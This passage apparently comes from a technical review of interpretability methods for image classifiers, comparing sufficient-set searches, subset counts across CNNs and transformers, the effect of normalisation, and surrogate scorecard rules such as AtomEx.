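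They then counted the sets that shared at most one patch with each other. With the widest beam, 59 percent of the photographs had one such set and 31 percent had two to five. These percentages don't fit the paper's own averages, a mean of 4.5 sets per photograph and a mode of three, so the 31 percent is only a rough estimate.

Shitole and colleagues introduced structured attention graphs to display the results. A graph starts with a few minimal sets, and each step down removes one patch and gives the new confidence. In one example, VGGNet mistook a seashore for a shopping cart because of a fence. Adding the fence's reflection raised the model's confidence from 52 percent to over 83 percent, but the reflection alone was not enough.

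The graphs helped people predict the network's behaviour. Sixty students saw pairs of partly hidden pictures and chose the one they thought the network would classify more confidently. Those given a graph got 8.6 of 10 questions right on average, while those given a heat map got 5.4 or 5.3, depending on the kind of map, which is barely better than guessing.

### Comparing networks by counting subsets

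In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024) used the same search to compare thirteen networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They set the beam width to five and blurred the hidden patches. After finding the minimal sets, they removed patches from each set one at a time until the network's confidence fell below half its value for the full picture. They counted the subsets that stayed above this level.

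If the patches in a set follow an AND rule, removing any of them should make the confidence collapse, so few subsets will count. Many more will count if each patch adds its own amount, because the confidence should then fall gradually. Jiang and colleagues call this gradual pattern "compositional", which is roughly an additive rule. They call a network "disjunctive" if it can use any of several small combinations, which is an OR rule over small AND sets.

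The table gives averages per photograph for six of the networks. Distilled DeiT-S is a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network.

| Network | Minimal sets | Patches per set | Subsets keeping at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (same design, modern training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, with design ideas from transformers) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
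| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt and ordinary transformers are closer to an additive rule, while other convolutional networks and distilled transformers are closer to an OR rule over small AND sets. Chance differences between training runs can't explain the gap. The team trained some of the networks three times, and the counts averaged 6,349 for Swin-T (standard deviation 488) and 432 for distilled DeiT-S (standard deviation 65).

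The evidence for the OR part is weaker. ResNet50 lost confidence quickly, but it had the fewest minimal sets of all thirteen networks, and so the fewest alternatives. The description fits convolutional networks with modern training and distilled transformers better, because they had more and smaller minimal sets. Jiang and colleagues stress that these are averages, and that any of the networks can show either pattern on a particular photograph.

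### The effect of normalisation

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network but has a count similar to a transformer's, so the choice between convolution and attention can't fully explain the difference. To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one design element at a time and retrained them. They first reduced the area that each unit covers, then replaced the normalisation method, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range.

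| Version | ConvNeXt-T: patches per set, subsets | Swin-T: patches per set, subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalisation | 6.1, 5,360 | 8.0, 7,268 |
| Smaller area, layer normalisation | 6.6, 3,090 | 7.5, 4,276 |
| Smaller area, group normalisation | 8.0, 7,477 | 9.4, 7,039 |
| Smaller area, batch normalisation | 6.5, 673 | 7.2, 943 |

Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the count by 78 percent in both networks, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues had not expected normalisation to matter so much.

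They suggest that the cause is how each method rescales a network's channels, which are its internal feature detectors. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer and group normalisation rescale across channels. With batch normalisation, a few very active channels could therefore dominate the prediction, and hiding the patches that activate them would sharply reduce the network's confidence. The strongest channels were indeed more dominant in the networks with batch normalisation.

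This evidence is only correlational. A more direct test would be to weaken the dominant channels in a trained network and check whether its confidence then falls more gradually. Normalisation also can't be the only influence, because distillation cut the count for DeiT-S by 81 percent without changing its layer normalisation.

### What the counts measure

Larger sets have more subsets, so a network can get a higher count just because it needs more patches. Removing patch A and then B gives the same subset as removing B and then A, so a tree of deletions contains that subset twice. The table shows how much this affects the count when each patch adds an equal share of the confidence.

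| Patches in the set | Different subsets keeping at least half | Entries in the tree of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 8 | 162 | 2,080 |

Under an AND rule, all four numbers would be 0. Doubling the size of the set without changing the rule multiplies the number of subsets by 16, or by 130 if each order of deletion counts separately. Jiang and colleagues do not describe adjusting for size or merging duplicates.

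The published averages suggest that one of these problems is substantial. ConvNeXt-T had 10.3 minimal sets per photograph, with about six patches each. If every set had exactly six patches, they would have at most about 640 subsets, but the reported count is 5,360. Either the tree counts many subsets repeatedly, or a minority of photographs with very large sets dominates the average, since a single set of 14 patches has more than 16,000 subsets.

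Average size doesn't explain the main findings, though. ConvNeXt-T has 18 times as many subsets as ResNet50, although its sets are smaller. Batch normalisation cut ConvNeXt-T's count by 78 percent but barely changed the size of its sets. Size could explain the effect of group normalisation, which added 1.4 patches per set in ConvNeXt-T. Each extra patch doubles the number of possible subsets, so this alone would raise the count from 3,090 to about 8,200, more than the 7,477 observed. A fairer measure would be the share of subsets that keep half the confidence, compared across sets of equal size.

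The counts also depend on measuring confidence as a probability instead of a logit. Suppose four patches matter, and two networks each add up their evidence in the logit. In the first, the logit starts at −4 and rises by 2 per patch, so four, three and two patches give probabilities of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. Ten smaller subsets therefore keep at least half the confidence. In the second, the logit starts at −22 and rises by 6 per patch. Four patches give 0.88 but three give only 0.02, so no smaller subset counts, just as under an AND rule. Batch normalisation might therefore make the confidence steeper without changing how the network combines regions. Measuring interactions in the logit would show whether the way it combines them had changed.

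A threshold rule such as two-of-three can also look disjunctive, because it has several small minimal sets.

### Hidden patches as unusual inputs

As with the shuffled photographs, a network may lose confidence because of the masking itself. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search on four networks with the hidden patches set to zero instead of blurred.

| Network | Subsets, blurred | Subsets, set to zero |
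|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 297 | 234 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled transformer) | 254 | 235 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 7,268 | 1,374 |

ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T still had the highest counts, but Swin-T's lead over ResNet50 shrank from a factor of 24 to 6. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size. This test is also more evidence that set size isn't the whole explanation, because ResNet50 now had larger sets than Swin-T (7.7 patches against 7.0).

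Jiang and colleagues think that zeros disturb the networks more than blur does. Alternatively, blurred patches may still provide evidence because they keep their colours and rough layout; a blurred beach, for example, is still a pale band below a blue one. Researchers could separate the two effects by measuring each network's confidence in the class when the whole picture is blurred.

Networks also differ in how well they classify images with missing regions. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment that removed half of each image at random. DeiT-S still classified 70 percent of the images correctly, but ResNet50 only 0.1 percent. ResNet50's confidence may therefore fall rapidly partly because it handles incomplete images poorly, and not because it applies an AND rule to the object's parts.

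*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a fill-in value by masking units inside the network, where zero means that a unit is inactive. Its search comes from a method for finding bugs in software. The search divides the units into groups and discards any group whose removal doesn't change the prediction. If it can't discard any, it tries smaller groups. It stops when removing any single remaining unit would change the prediction.

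In a convolutional network, the units are whole channels, so a sufficient set of units isn't a set of image regions. In a transformer, each unit belongs to one patch, but Khadka and colleagues mask it just before the final block, when it already contains information from other patches. This spread of information also makes local corrections fail in late layers. The method also returns only one sufficient set, even when several exist.

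### Sets that the search misses

A beam search of width five keeps only five candidates at each step, although there are 1,176 possible pairs of patches and almost 14 million possible groups of six, so the counts of minimal sets are probably too low. When Shitole and colleagues widened the beam from 3 to 15, the share of photographs with only one set fell from 65 to 59 percent.

The search also favours sets whose evidence builds up gradually, because it keeps the candidates with the highest confidence. If two patches must occur together and neither raises the confidence alone, the search may drop both before it tries the pair. This could make networks look more additive than they are.

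Forbidding overlap between sets makes the two-of-three rule look like an AND rule. Any two sufficient pairs under the two-of-three rule share an attribute, so the search returns only one pair.

### MULTEX

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, introduced MULTEX, which searches for sets of pixels and doesn't need a fixed grid. It accepts a set if the network's top class stays the same when everything else is masked. The search has four stages:

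1. **Rank the pixels.** MULTEX divides the picture into four random parts and tests every combination of them. It subdivides the parts that help preserve the class and tests again. Twenty rounds with different divisions produce a map of each pixel's "responsibility" for the class.
2. **Search locally.** It reveals only a small circle at a random position. If the class doesn't return, it enlarges the circle a few times, then moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility.
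3. **Trim.** Once a circle is sufficient, MULTEX starts again from a blank picture and adds the circle's pixels in order of responsibility until the class returns.
4. **Compare.** From all the sets found, it selects as many as possible without exceeding a chosen limit on overlap.

The exact responsibility of a pixel is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest contrastive set that contains it. For the bench attributes, each attribute's responsibility is 1 under an AND rule and ½ under an OR rule, whereas removal tests give redundant attributes a score of zero. However, responsibility is also ½ under the two-of-three rule, so it can't distinguish that rule from OR. MULTEX also only estimates responsibility rather than computing it exactly.

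Chockler and colleagues compared MULTEX with Shitole and colleagues' grid search, using a ResNet50 and 3,923 ImageNet photographs. They allowed no overlap between sets.

| Search and condition | Photographs with more than one set |
|---|---|
| Grid search, 90% of the original confidence | 30% |
| MULTEX, same top class and 90% of the original confidence | 48% |
| MULTEX, same top class only | 92% |

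The share of photographs with more than one sufficient set therefore depends heavily on how "sufficient" is defined. Requiring only that the top class stay the same is a weak condition. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a few pixels were enough to get "washbasin" as the top class, but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture.

Finding several sets can still expose an error that one set would not. In one photograph of a tennis player, two of the sets contained part of the racket, but a third contained part of the player's shorts. The model predicted "racket" from that part of the shorts alone, with slightly higher confidence than from either part of the racket.

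Chockler and colleagues criticise the grid search because a set can reach 90 percent of the original confidence while another class ranks higher. On ImageNet, this happened for only 6 percent of the sets it found. Jiang and colleagues found only 7 to 13 minimal sets per photograph. Chockler and colleagues also object that the search gives thousands of explanations per image, but these are subsets of the minimal sets and by definition fall short of the 90 percent level.

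No search can list every sufficient set for every rule, because there can be too many. Chockler and colleagues prove that an image with n regions can have as many minimal sufficient sets as there are ways to choose half of the regions. A threshold rule can reach this maximum. If any 24 of 49 patches are enough, there are about 63 trillion minimal sets, but no more than two of them can be chosen without overlap. A search that only looks for non-overlapping sets could therefore mistake this rule for an OR rule with two alternatives.

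### Sets that are both sufficient and contrastive

Kelly and Chockler call a minimal sufficient set a "sufficient explanation" and a minimal contrastive set a "necessary explanation". They define a "complete explanation" as a minimal set that is both sufficient and contrastive.

A complete explanation reveals backups that a sufficient one can leave out. Under an OR rule for wood and beach, wood is sufficient alone, but masking it doesn't change the decision. The complete explanation must therefore include the beach as well. It still doesn't identify the rule, because wood and beach together are also a complete explanation under an AND rule, and under the two-of-three rule. The sizes of all three kinds of explanation distinguish these cases:

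| Rule | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive attribute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND (two attributes) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| OR (two attributes) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Kelly and Chockler's algorithm ranks the pixels by responsibility, then adds them in that order, one at a time, to a blank picture while masking them in the full one. It stops when the first picture gets the original class with enough confidence and the second no longer does. A further stage adds pixels until the confidence also matches that of the original picture. Because the algorithm follows a single ranking, it finds only approximately minimal sets.

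Kelly and Chockler tested ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T on three collections of photographs. Sufficient explanations covered about 4 percent of the picture on average, while complete explanations that also matched the original confidence covered about 53 percent. Not all of the extra area contains backup evidence. For the washbasin, for example, a complete explanation had a confidence of 0.76, and adding the pixels needed to match the full picture's confidence lowered it to 0.6. The explanation and the added pixels together covered 82 percent of the image.

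Masking a complete explanation also shows what the network predicts from the rest of the image. When the region around the snout was masked in a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 instead predicted a guenon, another monkey. Identifying the species required the masked region, but the rest of the image was still enough for the network to predict a monkey.

### Newer networks

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared sufficient pixel sets in 15 networks, some with about a billion parameters. The study used the same responsibility ranking on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept only the highest-ranked set for each.

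| Network family | Average share of the picture needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% |
| EVA (large transformers) | 5–7% |
| Other vision transformers | 10–16% |
| ResNet152 | 13–14% |
| Inception (older convolutional networks) | 23–25% |

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake call the largest models "myopic" and suggest that they may be overfitted. But the pretraining of both EVA and ConvNeXt-V2 used partly masked pictures, so these models may handle masked pictures better. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake themselves consider the size of a set a good indicator of how well a network copes with masked pictures.

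The sets also differed in location between network families. The average overlap between the best networks of each family was 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. Jiang and colleagues had found that heat maps from one type of network worked less well for others. Averaging the predictions of a ConvNeXt-T, a Swin-T and a ResNet50 raised accuracy to 82.9 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for the best of the three. This gain fits the idea that different networks learn different parts of the available evidence. Low overlap is weaker evidence for that idea, because if a picture has several sufficient sets, two networks that can both use all of them may still rank different ones first.

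*I Am Big, You Are Little* therefore measures how little of a picture is enough, not how many alternative sets a network has. So does *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which finds small sufficient masks across different architectures and image resolutions. Neither paper repeats the subset counts, so the evidence on normalisation still comes from the networks Jiang and colleagues trained. Chockler and colleagues ran MULTEX on newer designs and found fewer alternative sets in a vision transformer than in a ResNet50, while a large ConvNeXt resembled the ResNet50. The ConvNeXt result agrees with the many small sets Jiang and colleagues found in ConvNeXt-T, but the experiment doesn't test how quickly confidence falls within a set.

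Multiple sufficient sets may be rarer outside everyday photographs. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) reports that no image in its brain-scan and skin-lesion collections had more than one sufficient set. In these images, the evidence for disease may often be in one place, such as a single tumour.

### From regions to attributes

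Image regions do not correspond one to one with attributes. Two separate patches of a wooden bench may each be sufficient because both show wood, so the network could depend on a single attribute even though the search finds an OR rule over regions. A single patch may also show both wood and part of a backrest, in which case it could be sufficient on its own even if the network follows an AND rule that requires both attributes. A set of six patches may show just one attribute, such as the outline of the bench.

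Regions that follow the contents of the image can reduce this problem. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) runs the beam search on superpixels, small areas of similar colour, instead of square patches. An experimenter would still have to edit the attribute itself, such as by replacing the wood in every region, to find out whether two sets depend on the same attribute.

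Automatic grouping can also hide alternatives. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a small network trained to summarise a bird classifier in a few features. Male downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head that females lack. The small network combined this spot and a different cue for females into a single feature, in effect "A or B". This feature predicted the classifier's output well, so nothing in the training required the network to separate the two cues.

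## Rules fitted to a classifier's decisions over many images

A sufficient set describes one photograph. To describe how a network recognises a whole class, researchers can look for parts that recur across many photographs, such as wheels or rows of windows, and write the decision as one rule over these parts. One way to find this rule is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's decisions. Unlike a heat map, the rule shows how the parts combine. But researchers fit it to ordinary photographs, in which an object's parts usually occur together, so several rules can fit equally well.

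### How AtomEx builds a scorecard

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, write the decision for one class as a scorecard. A part earns a fixed number of points if it covers enough of the picture, and the card accepts the picture if the total reaches a required score. The classifier they explain is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which they leave unchanged. For each class, AtomEx works as follows:

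1. It runs the transformer on 16 slightly shifted copies of each picture and saves the internal description of every patch just before the last block. Together, the copies give a 56 × 56 grid with one description every four pixels.
2. It assigns each grid point to one of 20 groups, according to which of 20 learned prototypes its description most resembles. Ten groups can influence the decision, and the other ten collect everything irrelevant.
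3. It trains a small convolutional network, the surrogate, to predict whether the classifier will choose the class. The surrogate sees only where the ten usable groups are. More of a group can only raise its score or only lower it, depending on the group's sign. The prototypes change during this training too, and a penalty on long boundaries keeps the groups compact.
4. It freezes the groups and replaces the surrogate with a card that uses only the groups with a positive sign.

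The card accepts a picture if

Σ pₖ × [aₖ > mₖ] ≥ T,

where aₖ is the share of the picture that group k covers, mₖ is its area threshold, pₖ is its points and T is the required score. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nobody labels the parts beforehand. Tredowicz and colleagues named the groups after looking at them.

### A school bus and a beagle

The school-bus card has six groups and requires 5 points. Roof signs and lights, yellow panels, and rows of windows are worth 4 points each. Wheels, dark glass, and the road under the bus are worth 2 each. In the published example, a school bus scores 14 points. An ambulance scores only 2, for its wheels. Its dark glass covers too little of the picture to count, and the other four groups add no points.

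The beagle card requires 6 points. The table shows how much of the picture each group covers for a beagle and for a black dog that the classifier does not classify as a beagle.

| Group | Points | Area needed | Beagle | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 5 | 0.64% | 5.23% | 0.03% |
| Paws and legs | 2 | 0.86% | 1.34% | 0.13% |
| Muzzle and face | 2 | 4.82% | 4.21% | 0.19% |
| Ears | 2 | 0.67% | 4.66% | 10.84% |
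| Neck and back | 2 | 1.28% | 4.62% | 1.28% |
| **Total points** | | | **11** | **4** |

Both cards are threshold rules with a lot of redundancy. On the beagle card, the top of the head plus any one other group is enough to pass, as are any three of the other four groups, so there are eight minimal sufficient sets. The school-bus card has 13. No single group is sufficient or necessary on either card. For example, the beagle in the table would still pass with exactly 6 points if the top of its head didn't count.

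With different points, a scorecard can express an AND rule, an OR rule or some mixtures of the two. Tredowicz and colleagues also fitted scorecards to classifiers of heart ultrasound videos, and one of these in effect followed the rule "A, or B and C". But no scorecard can accept the pairs AB and CD while rejecting AC and BD. Both sets of pairs contain the same four parts, so their points have the same total. That total would have to be at least 2T for the first two pairs to reach the threshold T, and less than 2T for the last two to fall below it.

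### Agreement on ordinary pictures

Tredowicz and colleagues measured how often the cards agreed with the classifier, giving equal weight to the pictures it accepts and those it rejects. Over twenty randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with three training runs each, the cards agreed 98.4 percent of the time and the surrogates 98.9 percent. Of the 60 cards, 58 used four to six groups. A short threshold rule is therefore enough to predict nearly all of these decisions.

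It is much less clear that the classifier itself follows a threshold rule, because other rules over the same groups did about as well:

| Rule | Agreement, one condition | Agreement, six conditions | Similar pictures correctly rejected, six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 97.6% | 98.4% | 62% |
| Scoring system with positive and negative points | 97.5% | 98.4% | 62% |
| Decision tree | 97.4% | 97.6% | 72% |

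A card with one group agrees with the classifier 97.6 percent of the time, and the other groups add less than one percentage point. Agreement alone therefore supports the claim that a single part is decisive almost as well as it supports a threshold rule.

One group may predict so much because it represents more than a part. The "top of the head" group covers almost none of the black dog's head, so it seems to represent the top of a *beagle's* head. AtomEx takes its descriptions from late in the transformer, where each patch already contains information from the rest of the picture. The network may therefore have combined shape, colour and context before AtomEx forms its groups, and the card can't show that step.

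The number of groups on a card is also not the number of attributes the classifier uses. Three of the five positive beagle groups lie mostly on the head. Separate training runs divided school buses into nearly the same groups, but the muzzle group from one beagle run had no counterpart in another. Some groups cover the surroundings instead of the object. In the example pictures for "paddle", no paddle was visible, and the groups lay on people's caps and along the boat.

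### Similar classes

The last column of the table comes from a harder test. Most pictures in the main test are easy to reject because they look nothing like the class in question, so Tredowicz and colleagues also tested each class on pictures from the five classes most similar to it in the classifier's final layer. Of the pictures from these classes that the classifier rejected, the cards rejected only 62 percent and the surrogates 65 percent. The beagle card rejected just 16 percent, because bassets and foxhounds have many of the same parts. The school-bus card accepted a fire engine, which scored 8 points for its windows, dark glass and wheels.

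Such errors matter more when the class is rare. Tredowicz and colleagues estimate that if the classifier labeled one picture in a thousand as a beagle, it would give that label to only 9 percent of the pictures their surrogate accepted.

A card that also subtracts points for opposing evidence rejected 31 percent of the pictures similar to beagles, but the average over the twenty random classes barely changed. The decision tree did better, perhaps because it can require a group to be absent. A more basic problem is that a card for one class doesn't include the scores of the other classes. The classifier chooses the highest of 1,000 scores, so it can reject a picture with plenty of evidence for "beagle" because "basset" scores even higher.

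### Agreement after parts are removed

Suppose all pictures of school buses show a roof sign, yellow panels and a row of windows, and no other pictures show any of these parts. An AND rule, an OR rule and a scorecard that gives each part one point and requires at least two points would then give the same answer on every picture. Agreement with a classifier on ordinary pictures therefore can't show which of these rules it follows.

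| Picture | AND | OR | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bus, all three parts | yes | yes | yes |
| Any other ordinary picture, no parts | no | no | no |
| Bus with one part removed | no | yes | yes |
| Bus with two parts removed | no | yes | no |

All three rules give the same decisions on ordinary pictures and differ only on edited ones. If the classifier followed the AND rule, removing any one part would always change its decision but never the card's.

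Tredowicz and colleagues ran this kind of test by replacing the pixels of one positive group with pixels from another picture. The classifier changed its decision in 84 of 1,040 edits for beagles and 79 of 1,216 for school buses. The surrogate matched only 2 to 4 percent of these changes, and the cards matched 2.4 percent for beagles and 10.1 percent for school buses. The surrogate was better at predicting whether the classifier's score would rise or fall, and was right for 72 percent of beagle edits and 77 percent of school-bus edits.

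The cards rarely follow because pictures typically score well above the number of points they need. A typical beagle picture had 6 points more than it needed and a typical school-bus picture had 7, while no group was worth more than 5. Losing one group therefore can't change the card's decision on such a picture. The fitting procedure does little to constrain this surplus, because the pictures it uses seldom lack a part.

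Overall agreement on the edited pictures would have hidden the problem, because the classifier seldom changed its decision. A rule that always kept its original answer would have matched the classifier on 92 percent of the beagle edits and 94 percent of the school-bus edits.

The pictures had about four positive groups each. Removing one group changed the classifier's decision in 8 percent of beagle edits and 6 percent of school-bus edits. Removing all the positive groups together changed it in 83 and 77 percent of cases, compared with 14 and 7 percent when the same shape was cut out elsewhere. This is evidence against an AND rule over these groups in most pictures. An OR rule, a threshold rule and an additive rule with some margin would all produce this pattern, so telling them apart would require removing the groups in pairs and threes. Incomplete removal could also contribute, because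 the groups are fragmented and removing one may leave pieces of a part behind.

Surrogates followed a classifier's changes much better on chest X-rays, with 72 percent of the changes followed for fluid around the lungs and 59 percent for fluid in the lungs. Tredowicz and colleagues suggest that such a decision is easier to imitate because it depends on a single score, with no competing classes. The classifier, images and grid also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Training the ImageNet surrogates on the classifier's confidence instead of its yes-or-no decision raised the share of changes they followed to only 12 percent.

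On the ultrasound videos, four classifiers each agreed with their surrogates on 87 to 94 percent of ordinary test samples. When Tredowicz and colleagues removed the colours that show blood flow, only one classifier's scores mostly moved in the direction its surrogate predicted. That surrogate still agreed with the classifier on 93 to 95 percent of the edited samples, while agreement for the other three fell to between 53 and 82 percent.

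*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models for tables of data, requires a surrogate rule to still match the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

### An additive surrogate is not an additive classifier

Tredowicz and colleagues also report that when they switched groups on and off inside the surrogate in every combination, an additive model explained 99.97 percent of the variation in the surrogate's logit. This helps explain why a simple card can replace the surrogate with so little loss.

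The figure was calculated without the classifier, so it does not describe the classifier's behavior. In Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs, by contrast, the trained network classified the altered pictures, and adding up the separate effects explained 99.6 percent of the variation in accuracy. A comparable experiment here would remove the groups from the photographs in a factorial design and record the classifier's logit.

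### Can people apply the cards?

In an online study, thirty people tried to predict the classifier's answers from three scorecards. For each card, they studied six solved examples and then answered yes or no for eight new photographs, without being told which class the card described. They agreed with the classifier on 60.4 percent of the photographs (95 percent confidence interval 56.1 to 64.7). Guessing would give 50 percent, and applying the cards perfectly would give 87.5 percent.

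Agreement was 79 percent on photographs of the class, but 30 percent on three lookalikes that the card wrongly accepted. Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that participants followed the card in those cases. But the participants may simply have noticed the resemblance, since they answered yes to 65 percent of all the photographs. The study deliberately included many lookalikes, so overall agreement would probably be higher on randomly selected photographs.

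### Class rules built from sufficient sets

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* builds a class rule from the minimal sufficient sets of individual pictures. A user first labels parts such as "head" and "wing" in a small sample of pictures. The method transfers these labels to other pictures by matching regions that look alike, and on average 84 percent of the transferred labels are correct. A beam search then finds several sufficient sets of regions in each picture, and the method translates each set into part names, such as {head, wing, beak}.

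Finally, it selects the set that applies to the most pictures, then the set that applies to the most of the remaining pictures, and so on. The result is an OR of several AND rules, for example "head and wing, or beak and tail". This form can express the combination of pairs that a scorecard cannot. It has no points or area thresholds and can't require a part to be absent.

Each AND rule has some experimental support because it comes from regions that were sufficient in an edited picture, whereas AtomEx builds its cards without edited pictures. But the check of the finished rule is weaker, because it measures how many new pictures of the class the rule covers and not whether the rule rejects other classes. Nearly every bird has a head and a beak, and the paper notes that one explanation may hold for several classes, so the rule isn't a surrogate for the classifier.

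The selection step can also hide redundancy. Suppose the head alone is sufficient in all 100 pictures of a bird, and the wing alone is sufficient in 90 of them. The method selects {head} and stops, because {head} covers every picture. The class rule then includes only the head, although the search had already identified the wing as a backup in 90 pictures.

Other methods allow negation in their rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes NeSyViT, which extracts an ordered list of logical rules from a vision transformer. One rule classifies a picture as a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. The rule could work well if the only alternative is a kitchen, but taken alone it would also classify a beach as a bathroom.

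### Concept circuits read from the weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for connections inside the transformer instead of fitting a rule to its decisions. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the transformer's MLP layers, which process each patch separately. The transcoder uses thousands of features, but only a few are active at a time. People can interpret many of these features as concepts, such as "wheels" or "windows", by looking at the pictures that activate them most.

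The result is a graph of concepts. The strength of the connection from concept s to a later concept t is

strength = (how often s and t are active together) × (d · e),

where d is the total that s writes to the layers in between, e is the pattern that activates t, and d · e measures how well they match. The first factor is needed because two concepts can have a large weight between them and almost never occur together.

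Chen and colleagues checked the graph on 50 ImageNet classes by setting each class's ten most strongly connected concepts to their average values. The table shows the classification accuracy of three transformers.

| Model | Unchanged | Ten random concepts averaged | Ten strongest concepts averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO (trained without labels) | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 70% | 66% | 44% |

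The strongest concepts clearly affect the models' decisions, most of all in CLIP. Selecting concepts by the weights alone, or only by how often they occur together, had a smaller effect.

The graph can also reveal shortcuts, which appear as concepts that have a large weight but seldom occur with the class. Examples were graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. In a related experiment on Waterbirds, the researchers suppressed features that appeared in the circuit for only one type of background. Accuracy on waterbirds shown against land rose from 48 to 71 percent.

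A graph of this kind shows which concepts contribute to another concept and how strongly, but not the logical rule that combines them, because it omits each feature's activation threshold. In the transcoder, a feature becomes active only when its total input passes a learned threshold. With the same connections, a high threshold can produce an AND rule and a low one an OR rule, as with the cut-offs for the additive bench detector.

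The transcoder also reflects attention only indirectly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Attention moves information between patches, so the graph may miss how the network combines parts in different places. Their main check suppresses ten concepts at once, which shows that the concepts matter as a group but not whether "windows" can replace "wheels".
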